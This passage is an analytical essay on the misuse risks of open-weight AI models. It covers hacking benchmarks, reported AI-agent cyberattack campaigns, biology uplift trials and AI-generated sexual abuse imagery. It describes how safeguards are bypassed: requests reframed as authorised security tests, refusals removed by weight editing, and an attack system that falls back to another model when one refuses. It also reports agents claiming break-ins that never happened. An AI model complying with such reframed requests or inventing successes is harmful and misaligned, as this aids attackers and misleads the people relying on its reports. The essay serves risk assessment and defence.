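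Scoring causes larger differences. Mythos Preview got 57% on ExploitBench in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) but built complete exploits in only 14% of attempts in Anthropic's test. CAISI gives partial credit by measuring the share of 16 milestones that a model reaches on each flaw, while Anthropic counts only complete exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32% by CAISI's method without completing any exploits. Partial credit can show a model improving before it succeeds at anything, but complete exploits are a better measure of whether it can break into a browser today.

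A model's measured capability also depends on how much computing it is allowed to use. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which timed ten security professionals to estimate how long tasks take people. With two million tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex could complete half of the tasks that take an expert about 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. A test with a low token limit can therefore make a model look much weaker than it would be for an attacker who lets it run longer. Lyptus estimated that open models lag 5.7 months behind closed ones.

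Public tests may also make open-weight models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost half. It also notes that some testers reach open models through outside hosting companies, which could make the models look weaker than they are if the companies run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers.

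The tests also differ in how much of an attack they cover. GLM-5.3 built exploits for V8 in Anthropic's test but could not break into Chrome in Epoch AI's. These results are compatible because V8 is one component of Chrome, and Epoch AI required the model to get past the browser's other defences too.

A lag of four to five months at release seems a fair estimate for individual hacking skills in mid-2026. The lag was probably longer for long, end-to-end attacks, though the evidence there is thinner. It is best understood as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a given ability. It doesn't measure how much an open-weight release adds to what criminals can do, because CAISI tests the capabilities of closed models with outer safeguards such as filters switched off, while the public gets those models with the filters on.

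### From a test score to a break-in

The simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones in some ways. "The Last Ones" has no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, an attacker is not penalized for setting off an alert, and the designers built in a route to the goal. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain first. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access and told to do so. Many dental practices and small manufacturers could have networks like these, but probably few banks do.

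Even a perfectly realistic test would supply only one of the numbers needed to estimate harm. Suppose a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten against networks as weak as the simulated one, and never against stronger ones. If criminals make 10,000 attempts in a year and 5% of their targets are that weak, they will break into 50 networks. If they make 200 attempts, they will break into one. The test measures the one-in-ten success rate, but estimating harm also requires the number of attempts, the share of targets that are that weak, and the cost of a break-in to the victim.

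Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions the argument that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet OpenAI released it to the public without a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat benchmark scores as forecasts of harm. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with filters and can ban the accounts of people who misuse it, so the lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about a model that anyone can alter and run in private.

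Hardware requirements may limit misuse less than the size of the strongest models suggests. Tom's Hardware points out that an altered copy of GLM-5.3 needs enormous computing power to run at a workable speed. However, the $20.40 exploit came from the smaller Flash version.

### How easily safeguards come off

Tests of safeguards measure whether a model will help with a harmful request, not whether it is able to. Chinese open-weight models have improved by this measure. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. A year later, GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective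 of 30 published jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed.

But those requests stated a criminal purpose. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to build exploits on ten ExploitBench tasks without stating such a purpose, the model never refused. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did not refuse in similar tests either. A criminal can get the same help by leaving out the motive. Still, it is hard to call the lack of refusals a malfunction, because security professionals build exploits for legitimate reasons and would find a model that refused much less useful.

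Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. Of these safeguards, only the training comes with the downloaded weights.

Anthropic tested how well that training held up. GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request. When the researchers presented the request as an authorised security exercise, the model complied 64% of the time, and another simple technique raised this to 92%. They also made an "abliterated" copy by editing the model's weights to suppress refusals, and that copy complied every time. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the editing cut the refusal rate from above 90% to 2% or 3%, while the model's general scientific ability stayed about the same. Other developers had published their own altered versions within days of the launch, so a criminal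 wouldn't need to know how to edit the weights.

Fasano and colleagues say that these attacks did not succeed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own product against a few techniques, and others might work better. If they did, Anthropic could fix the problem for every user, which Z.ai can't do. Refusal training in an open-weight model probably still stops some impulsive users, but it is unlikely to stop anyone willing to spend an afternoon looking for an altered copy.

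### Biology: the worst case and the novice

Users can retrain an open-weight model, so testing only the released version can miss capabilities it could gain. OpenAI tried to account for this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model, as a capable attacker might, to be as good as possible at tasks relevant to biological threats, with access to a web browser. OpenAI did the same for hacking.

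The retrained model still did worse in both areas than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but not by enough to stop OpenAI from publishing.

This is a better test than checking whether the released version refuses, and other developers could copy it. But the study's "worst case" is the worst that one team achieved with the methods and data of mid-2025. Other people can keep trying as long as copies exist, and their methods will improve. The study also compared test scores, so it did not measure how much the model would help a person.

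CAISI has tested the biology safeguards of GLM-5.2, a 2026 model. The model answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. A confident but wrong answer could therefore count against GLM-5.2 as much as a useful one. The result is evidence of weaker safeguards, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could help anyone make a weapon.

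In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Together, the tasks resembled part of the work of producing a virus. Four people with models (about 5.2%) completed the central series of tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show much either way.

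The novices with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their chance of success. The trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, which plainly did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but less so about the open-weight models of late 2026, which are considerably more capable.

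Novices gained much more when the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts without models on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

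The results of the two trials are consistent if models are good at supplying knowledge but are a poor substitute for practice at the bench, such as keeping cells alive or noticing that a sample is contaminated. That would make someone with laboratory training but gaps in their knowledge more worrying than a complete beginner. There are far fewer trained biologists than beginners, but one would be enough to start an outbreak. Neither trial tested people with training and knowledge gaps, and if they are the ones who benefit from models, a study of beginners could miss most of the risk.

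### Does filtering the training data last?

Abliteration works because a model that refuses a question may still know the answer. Developers could remove the dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the training data, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning.

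The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models were more than ten times as resistant as those protected by earlier methods that add safeguards after training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that small changes to an attack could defeat such protections, even ones that had seemed durable in their inventors' own tests.

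O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool. So filtering gives the most protection where the information is hard to find, and rather little where an agent with a browser can look it up. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, but the model in its worst-case study had a browser and could recover part of what it had missed. The retrained model still fell short of o3, which is mildly encouraging.

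It's also unclear whether the result holds for much larger models. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had less than a hundredth as many parameters as GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion, and a larger model might work out some of the missing material from the ordinary biology it had learned. An attacker with more money could also fine-tune for longer than the researchers did. For now, "lasting" protection therefore means that undoing it takes more data and computing power than undoing refusals does. That is still useful if the people most likely to misuse a model have little of either.

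Filtering seems much less promising as a defense against hacking. A developer can probably remove most text about dangerous viruses and still have a model that is useful to nearly everyone, including most biologists. But knowing how software fails is part of knowing how to program, and programming is one of the main uses companies pay for. Filtering also has to happen before the expensive part of training, so it can't protect models that developers have already published.

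## Reported cyberattacks that used open-weight models

On 29 October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike described an espionage campaign that ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), a group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy.

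### Espionage at a faster pace

Vapor Panda used ARTEX, an open-source agent framework. A Chinese security engineer had published it in July for penetration testing, which means finding a network's weaknesses by attacking it with the owner's permission. Help Net Security explains that a main agent assigns work to planning and worker agents, which keep what they learn in a shared record. When one way into a network fails, the agents try another. ARTEX doesn't include a model, so the user has to connect one.

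A person still directed the campaign. Recovered transcripts contain instructions in Chinese, including one to find Windows machines that lacked CrowdStrike's protective software. To attack a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a 2022 file from the mail server. It contained authentication keys that probably nobody had changed since, and the agents used them to forge an administrator's credentials and read mailboxes. The techniques were familiar, and the model mainly added speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a hacker at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

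CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that Vapor Panda had compromised about 140 of the organisations it targeted. This estimate includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed further activity by the attackers at only nine organisations, where they installed a backdoor (a hidden way to return) and explored the network, so nine is the minimum number of serious intrusions. Neither figure measures how much information the group stole.

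The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 says hackers linked to the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and to write malicious software, according to NDTV. One group used DeepSeek to write exploit code. Another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains, and a third used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email. TeamT5 has scripts and logs from such operations, which are good evidence that hackers used the model. The doubling is weaker evidence of what the model contributed, since the groups may have increased their attacks for other reasons.

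TeamT5 had not yet recorded an attack with Kimi K3, which it thought too expensive for hackers to run. DeepSeek's low prices and lax safeguards attracted them. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the FBI gave similar reasons in a 13 November alert for why DeepSeek's Flash models dominate attackers' use of ARTEX. Those models were capable enough and fairly cheap, and they showed no noticeable guardrails when a user described the work as penetration testing. Tests of the strongest open-weight models may therefore be a poor guide to what most attackers are using now.

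### An agent that failed without its operator

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, observed a less successful campaign in unusual detail. A hacker in Zhuhai, China, had connected DeepSeek to an agent framework called Hermes Agent and controlled the agent through the messaging app Telegram. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent first tried to exploit a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded public exploit code, listed 84 installations and found one running a vulnerable version, but that machine's settings blocked the attack.

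The agent then compared other products and chose n8n, a popular program for automating office tasks. A search engine for internet-connected devices listed 25,209 installations in China. The agent sampled about 100 of them, probed roughly 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. The exploit needed a form that anyone could use without logging in. The agent had found no such form by the end of the recovered session, even after scanning more than 50 further targets.

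The same hacker had more success working by hand with conventional scripts, taking data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, which companies use to manage access to their networks, and running commands on 11 installations of Marimo, a programming tool. A closed model may have helped, since the hacker had given OpenAI's Codex access to the folders where the exploits were being developed, but the chat logs did not survive.

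Unit 42 concluded that the autonomous attacks failed only narrowly, because targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. That is true, but the agent had set out to find such targets and found none. The stronger point in the agent's favour is that it did in minutes what Unit 42 says would take a person hundreds of hours, so a hacker could let it fail many times. But the agent also ruined the operation by exposing its files. When the hacker asked it to start a file server, it shared the whole home directory, including passwords for AI services, target lists and its own logs, which is how Unit 42 saw them.

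### Thefts of financial data

The clearest harm to ordinary people was in South Korea, where a hacking campaign targeted at least nine banks from late September. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting about 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). CrowdStrike traced the campaign to a server running ARTEX with DeepSeek V4.1-flash as the main model, and found that the attacker had also used GLM-5.3 and the closed model Grok 4.6. The attacker may be a single 26-year-old in Guangdong, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026), but a man who answered the phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about it.

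If one person did break into several banks in a few weeks, that is some evidence of uplift. But the break-ins were through services at the edge of the banks' systems, such as a page where brokers check the progress of loans, and a skilled person might have done the same without AI, though more slowly.

Gambit Security, another security company, describes a hacker who used DeepSeek, Kimi and an older Claude model to attack up to 100 organisations in five days in September. The hacker spent about $8,000, or at most about $270 per site, to get into at least 30 websites and reach the details of more than 600,000 credit cards, according to El Balad's *مخترق صيني يستخدم وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي لاختراق أكثر من 100 شركة*. Gambit could not establish how many organisations the hacker breached in all. The access to card details may not have led to fraud, which banks can often prevent by cancelling the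 cards.

In Latin America, a criminal group called CyberCartel, active since at least 2012, used Claude, Grok and Kimi to target more than 400 financial institutions. The security start-up Straiker obtained a copy of the group's database, which held 4,493 records, including 903 account numbers, and found that AI agents had entered some bank accounts with little human help. Straiker did not say how many institutions the group had breached or how much money it took. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* refers to details stolen from over 400 institutions, but Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* gives 400 as the number of targets.

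According to DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı* (2026), CyberCartel's system sent a request to Kimi if Claude or another model refused it. If Kimi also refused, the system ran attack code that the group had written in advance.

### The same methods with closed models

Hackers had already done this kind of work with a closed model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations. The group got into a few of them. Tangermann reports in *Hackers Told Claude They Were Just Conducting a Test* that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. The hackers split the job into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it worked for a security firm. Claude's output also included break-ins that hadn't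 happened, so people had to check the results.

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack that took less than ten hours and would normally have taken human teams about two weeks. The attacker told Unit 42 during negotiations that the work relied on frontier models. The investigators found traces of several AI agents working in parallel, which supports the claim, but did not name a model. The attacker probably meant closed models, though "frontier" could include a strong open-weight model.

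Vapor Panda attacked almost seven times as many organisations as the 2025 group did. This difference shouldn't be attributed to openness, because models improved in the year between the two campaigns and ARTEX is built for running many attacks at once. The groups may also have had different aims.

### What "ran on DeepSeek" can mean

Most headlines omit the detail that matters most for judging open weights, which is whether the attacker used DeepSeek's own service, another company's service or downloaded weights.

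| Campaign | Models identified | How the attackers reached them |
|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda | Mainly DeepSeek, plus a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify | Not established; possibly on the group's own machines |
| Zhuhai hacker | DeepSeek for the autonomous attacks | DeepSeek's own service |
| South Korean banks | DeepSeek V4.1-flash, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6 | DeepSeek probably through a proxy or reseller |
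| CyberCartel | Claude, Grok, Kimi | Claude through a credential that Anthropic later revoked; route to Kimi not established |
| ConnectWise | None | Not established |
| 2025 espionage campaign | Claude | Anthropic's service |

None of these investigations confirmed that attackers had run downloaded weights on their own machines. The closest case is Vapor Panda, whose agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says only that the group may have saved money by running models itself. The reseller's role in the attacks on Korean banks is also an inference, which The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026) reports as likely.

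Other signs also suggest that attackers often rent or steal access to models. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with an exposed ARTEX console, 43 of which also ran software for passing on or reselling access to models. Amazon found one group stealing passwords for AI services and charging its search for more passwords to the stolen accounts. Attackers with a supply of stolen accounts have less need for open-weight models.

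The table includes the ConnectWise case because it is easy to miscount. ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other firms' computers. In October, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and links to the Chinese state took over ConnectWise's backup application and used ARTEX to try to enter more than 2,250 customers' systems. ARTEX is open source, but the attack may or may not have involved an open-weight model. Microsoft named no model, and ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews. Microsoft said that most of the group's targeting had failed, and the security company Huntress confirmed unauthorised entry to 162 accounts, according to Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026). The Vanguard USA, summarising the FBI alert, nonetheless reported that the compromise gave access to all 2,250.

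Attackers who use Claude Code aren't necessarily using Claude, because people can also connect other developers' models to this agent framework. The Korean attacker ran GLM-5.3 and Grok in Claude Code sessions. In June 2026, suspected Chinese operators attacked government and financial systems in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro chose the techniques and wrote the scripts, while Claude Code ran the commands. The attacks certainly involved Anthropic's software, but Claude may have done little of the reasoning.

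### How investigators know, and what they sell

Investigators identified the models in several of these cases because the attackers were careless. The Zhuhai hacker's agent published its own files, and the Korean attacker left session histories in folders that anyone could open. More careful attackers are harder to study. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) describes the same problem on criminal forums, where most of the evidence comes from unskilled users because capable ones leave very little.

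Private use of open-weight models is probably harder to detect than other use. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign by monitoring its own service. OpenAI disabled an account it linked to the Zhuhai hacker before Unit 42 shared its findings. When a group runs DeepSeek on its own machines, no provider is monitoring it, so investigators depend on a captured server or a mistake by the group. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that private use is rare.

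DeepSeek's popularity among attackers should also be compared with its popularity among other users. In the week after its release on 17 October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a site that gives developers access to many models, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Some attackers presumably chose a Flash model for the same reasons as other programmers, such as its low price. To show that DeepSeek appeals especially to criminals, the FBI would need to compare its share of attacks with its share of similar legitimate work, such as authorised penetration testing.

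Nearly all these reports come from companies that sell protection against cyberattacks, which gives them a reason to prefer large numbers and alarming interpretations. CrowdStrike's advice to potential victims includes installing the kind of software it makes, and Unit 42's report lists Palo Alto Networks products before the technical analysis. These companies have less reason to misreport which model an attacker used, such as by naming DeepSeek instead of Claude, so I expect the model names to be more reliable than the claims about what the attacks signify.

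Some findings have support from outside the company that published them. The Korean banks announced their own losses, and the news site The Information examined records of data stolen from one of CyberCartel's victims. Counts based on an agent's own logs are less trustworthy. Check Point found that ARTEX agents still fail and report successes that didn't happen, so investigators who don't check the logs against the victims' systems could repeat false claims.

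A few security companies have also played down the threat, which is more persuasive coming from them. Rohit Nambiar, who co-wrote Google's report on ARTEX, called the activity it described a warning shot from unsophisticated attackers and saw no evidence of hacking without any human involvement. Kaspersky studied a similar campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, where agents helped attackers take over administrator accounts in three to four days. It found that the attacks did not yet pose fundamentally new problems for detection.

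### Would closed weights have stopped these attacks?

The Zhuhai hacker probably didn't need open weights. DeepSeek could have monitored the hacker's account and closed it, as OpenAI did with the account it found. DeepSeek apparently didn't, which is a failing of its service, and a closed model with the same prices and the same tolerance for misuse would have served the hacker equally well.

Openness matters more when a company tries to cut hackers off. If DeepSeek began banning them, they could use the same model through another company or run it themselves. Hackers banned by Anthropic can open new accounts or buy access through a proxy, as the Zhuhai hacker did for Claude Code and Codex, but Anthropic can keep looking for them. Similarly, ARTEX's author took down the original files on 8 October because of the abuse, but copies and a commercial edition continue to circulate.

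CyberCartel's order of fallbacks is the most direct evidence that an open-weight model can take over when a closed one refuses. How much Kimi mattered depends on how often Claude refused. The operation may have depended on Kimi if Claude refused half of the requests, but hardly at all if it refused one in 100. Straiker could settle much of this by publishing the number of refusals and what followed each one. Even frequent refusals wouldn't prove that the operation needed Kimi, because the system could have fallen back on Grok, and some of the group's older code would have worked without any model.

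Unit 42 thinks safeguards on Western models pushed the Zhuhai hacker towards DeepSeek, and TeamT5's Charles Li says Chinese hackers want Western models but find them harder to misuse. Both accounts suggest that safeguards on closed models slow attackers down, but these safeguards don't stop a patient attacker. TeamT5 also found a group that got Claude Code to help it move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems by posing as an engineer doing security tests, much the same trick that worked in 2025.

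On this evidence, attackers have worked faster by using cheap, permissive models that also happen to be open-weight. Publishing the weights probably helped them somewhat, because it lets many companies host the models and makes a ban hard to enforce. No case so far shows an intrusion that would have failed if the attackers had been limited to hosted services.

### Black October

During the ARTEX campaigns, a series of serious software flaws came to light, and security professionals began to call the month "Black October". Five incidents became public between 16 and 23 October. They involved the programming language PHP, Google's decompression program Brotli, the home media server Plex, the code-hosting software GitLab, and eight keys belonging to eMudhra, a company that vouches for the identity of websites.

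The PHP flaws caused the most alarm because PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. Firms found the flaws with closed models. Sundararajan reports that Calif used OpenAI's models and that Google-owned Wiz used in-house ones. Experts had suspected since 2004 that this kind of attack was possible, but nobody had made one work. Details leaked before the fix was ready on 21 October, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, according to the Center for AI Safety.

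Confirmed damage was much smaller. Hacktron, a security company that reviewed the month's flaws one by one, lists one documented campaign, in which attackers took full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The researchers who discovered the campaign saw signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server but had no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. Wiz had seen no complete, successful PHP attack in its own data.

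One reason is that the attack depends on how each server arranges its memory, so an exploit that works on one usually fails on the next. Hacktron tested whether models could adapt the exploit. Frontier models did so within hours, but none of the open models it tried succeeded. Although this was a laboratory test, it makes open-weight models a less likely explanation for any PHP break-ins in those first weeks.

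The other four incidents also did less confirmed harm than the headlines implied. Attackers installed cryptocurrency-mining software on Plex servers, using flaws that Plex had fixed in early August, and nobody has published a count of victims. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the Brotli flaw as exploited, but when researchers replayed one recorded attack, its final stage failed in all 50 attempts. Nobody has publicly reported anyone exploiting GitLab's new flaw or misusing the eMudhra keys.

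Some organisations may have been breached without knowing it yet. Nearly half of those that Wiz found exposed to the PHP flaws were still vulnerable a week after disclosure. The flaws also caused disruption without any break-in, as governments took websites offline and engineers rushed out repairs. But this disruption happened because closed models found flaws faster than people could fix them. Open-weight models seem to have contributed very little to this part of Black October. Mother Jones concluded from the PHP case that they are not the only cause for concern in cybersecurity.

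### The rise in disclosed flaws

According to the Center for AI Safety, Google's threat researchers found that the number of flaws disclosed each month had doubled during 2026 because of AI. Mother Jones reports that Epoch AI counted a steeper rise in critical flaws at some of the largest technology companies and open-source projects, from a couple of dozen a month a few years ago to about 600 now.

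How much the discovery of more flaws helps attackers depends on the share they exploit. If that share stays at 1.4% while the number of flaws disclosed in a year doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, attackers would exploit 1,400 flaws instead of 700. If AI mostly finds obscure flaws that are no use to criminals, the share would fall and the increase would be smaller. Twice as many exploited flaws also might not cause twice as much damage, because some flaws affect more systems than others.

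Most software flaws known to have been found with a specific AI model were found with a closed one. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October update, many of them apparently found with Claude, a closed model. Finding a flaw is not harmful in itself, because the flaw already existed and a defender who finds it first can repair it.

Open-weight models could still add to the harm after a flaw is disclosed. A closed model might find a flaw, the developer might publish a fix, and an attacker might then use a cheaper open-weight model to attack people who haven't installed it. The Zhuhai hacker's agent tried this with public exploit code, and GLM-5.3 did a harder version of it with Firefox in Epoch AI's tests. To measure the effect, researchers would have to know which model attackers used for each exploited flaw, but attackers seldom leave enough evidence to show this.

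CrowdStrike's count of attacks by AI agents comes closer to measuring misuse. The company observed roughly 45 in September and 126 in part of October. Some of that rise may come from better detection, since ARTEX leaves its name in files and accounts, and CrowdStrike only learned to look for it that autumn. The count also includes attacks using both open and closed models. But it captures attacks that the statistics on flaws miss. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found that ARTEX users still rely on stolen credentials as well as unpatched systems. When an attacker logs in with a stolen password, there may be no software flaw to record.

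## Counts of sexual abuse imagery and other harm to individuals

Sexual images are easier to study than hacking, where investigators can rarely prove that a particular model helped a hacker break into a bank. The image survives, software can estimate which model produced it, and the people who make such images discuss their tools on forums. The models involved are mostly image and video generators, such as Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Alibaba's Wan. Many of them can run on a home computer, unlike Kimi K3.

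### Images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts may legally view child sexual abuse imagery to get it removed. In 2025 they found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of abuse, according to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). These included 3,443 videos, up from 13 the year before. Of the AI videos, 65% fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos the analysts saw. Nearly all the AI images showed girls. In the first half of 2026 the analysts confirmed 6,310 AI-generated still images, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

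The number of still images, however, fell by about a third from 2024 to 2025 before rising again. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a combined total of 15,036 images and videos for the two years, which implies about 7,000 stills in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025. The analysts have the impression that producers moved to video when several open video models came out in 2025, but they don't record this.

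The totals also depend on where analysts search and what the public reports to them. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some people make large sets of images of one child, so the totals do not show how many children are depicted. Much of the material stays on private devices or in encrypted chats. I would treat the figures as a minimum for how much exists and, at best, a rough guide to how fast it is growing.

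Reports involving generative AI to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children also rose, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025). But those reports include other kinds of exploitation, such as written guides to grooming.

A synthetic image of a real child has a victim, although some people argue that synthetic images have none. The IWF has followed the case of a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders share free models, trained on those photographs, that can generate new images of her. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, before these tools existed, nearly 70% of survivors whose abuse had been recorded said they constantly feared that someone would recognise them, and 30% said someone already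 had.

### Why offenders prefer models they can download

Someone who runs an image model on their own computer avoids a closed service's filters and logs, and the risk that the company will report them to the police. Stable Diffusion was released in August 2022 with a filter for sexual images, but anyone who had downloaded the model could switch it off.

Users can also adapt a model with a small add-on file that lets it generate a particular face or type of scene. These files work offline and are easy to share, which lets many people use a file that one person made. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 adapted models on a single dark-web forum, including some that reproduced the likeness of identified victims.

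The IWF says open-source systems remain the "tool of choice" for offenders. Some forums ban members who try to use cloud services such as xAI's Grok, because the company might trace them. This is good evidence of what these offenders prefer, since they are advising each other on how to avoid prison. It doesn't show what share of all abuse imagery comes from open models, because dark-web forums attract the people who care most about anonymity.

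*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also describes modified open-weight models as the most common tools for making synthetic abuse imagery of children. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper, the paper's lead author, called sexual deepfakes one of the first areas where AI has done truly widespread harm. The paper and the talk both draw on the IWF's observations, so they add little independent confirmation.

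### Celebrities, classmates and strangers

For adults, researchers have counted both adapted models and images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, by the end of 2024. They had been downloaded 14.9 million times. The researchers also labelled by hand roughly 2,000 models of identifiable people on Civitai and Hugging Face, and 96% depicted women. At least one model tagged "Celebrity" depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

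These counts cover tools that can depict a real person, and people don't always use them for sexual purposes. About 15% of the models were tagged "sexy" and very few were tagged "nude", but uploaders had a reason to avoid these tags because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people. One download might lead to no sexual images or to thousands.

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified 24,105 fake images and videos in 41 days of posts, starting in late January 2026, on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where people request sexual images of real people. They used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each one. The detector attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to Hunyuan. Developers have published weights for all four families, though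 some users may have used the models through hosted services.

The researchers did not attribute 2,363 real photographs edited to remove clothing, because the detector is unreliable on partly edited images. This is a significant gap, since commercial "undressing" apps and closed image editors can make such pictures.

On the board, 55.8% of the items showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Some of this difference arises because the earlier research covered a marketplace that allowed only celebrities. The finding still suggests that when people can request anyone, they often choose someone who isn't famous. Most requesters don't need to own or understand a model, because a small group of regulars fulfils the requests. The most prolific regular posted 780 items.

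### What victims report

Report Remove, a British service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline, lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports in which the child believed at least some of the images were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery* (2026). Analysts confirmed illegal imagery in 268 of those 420 reports. The figures include images made with ordinary photo editing, and children usually can't know which tool someone used.

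Surveys suggest a much larger problem but measure it loosely. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had experienced such an image. Neither figure is the share of teenagers depicted in these images. In a school of 1,000 students, 150 could have heard of the same image.

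The offenders are often young too. In South Korea, thousands of deepfakes circulated in 2024, affecting more than 200 schools and universities. According to the IWF, teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92% of the victims, and more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

### When closed services make the same images

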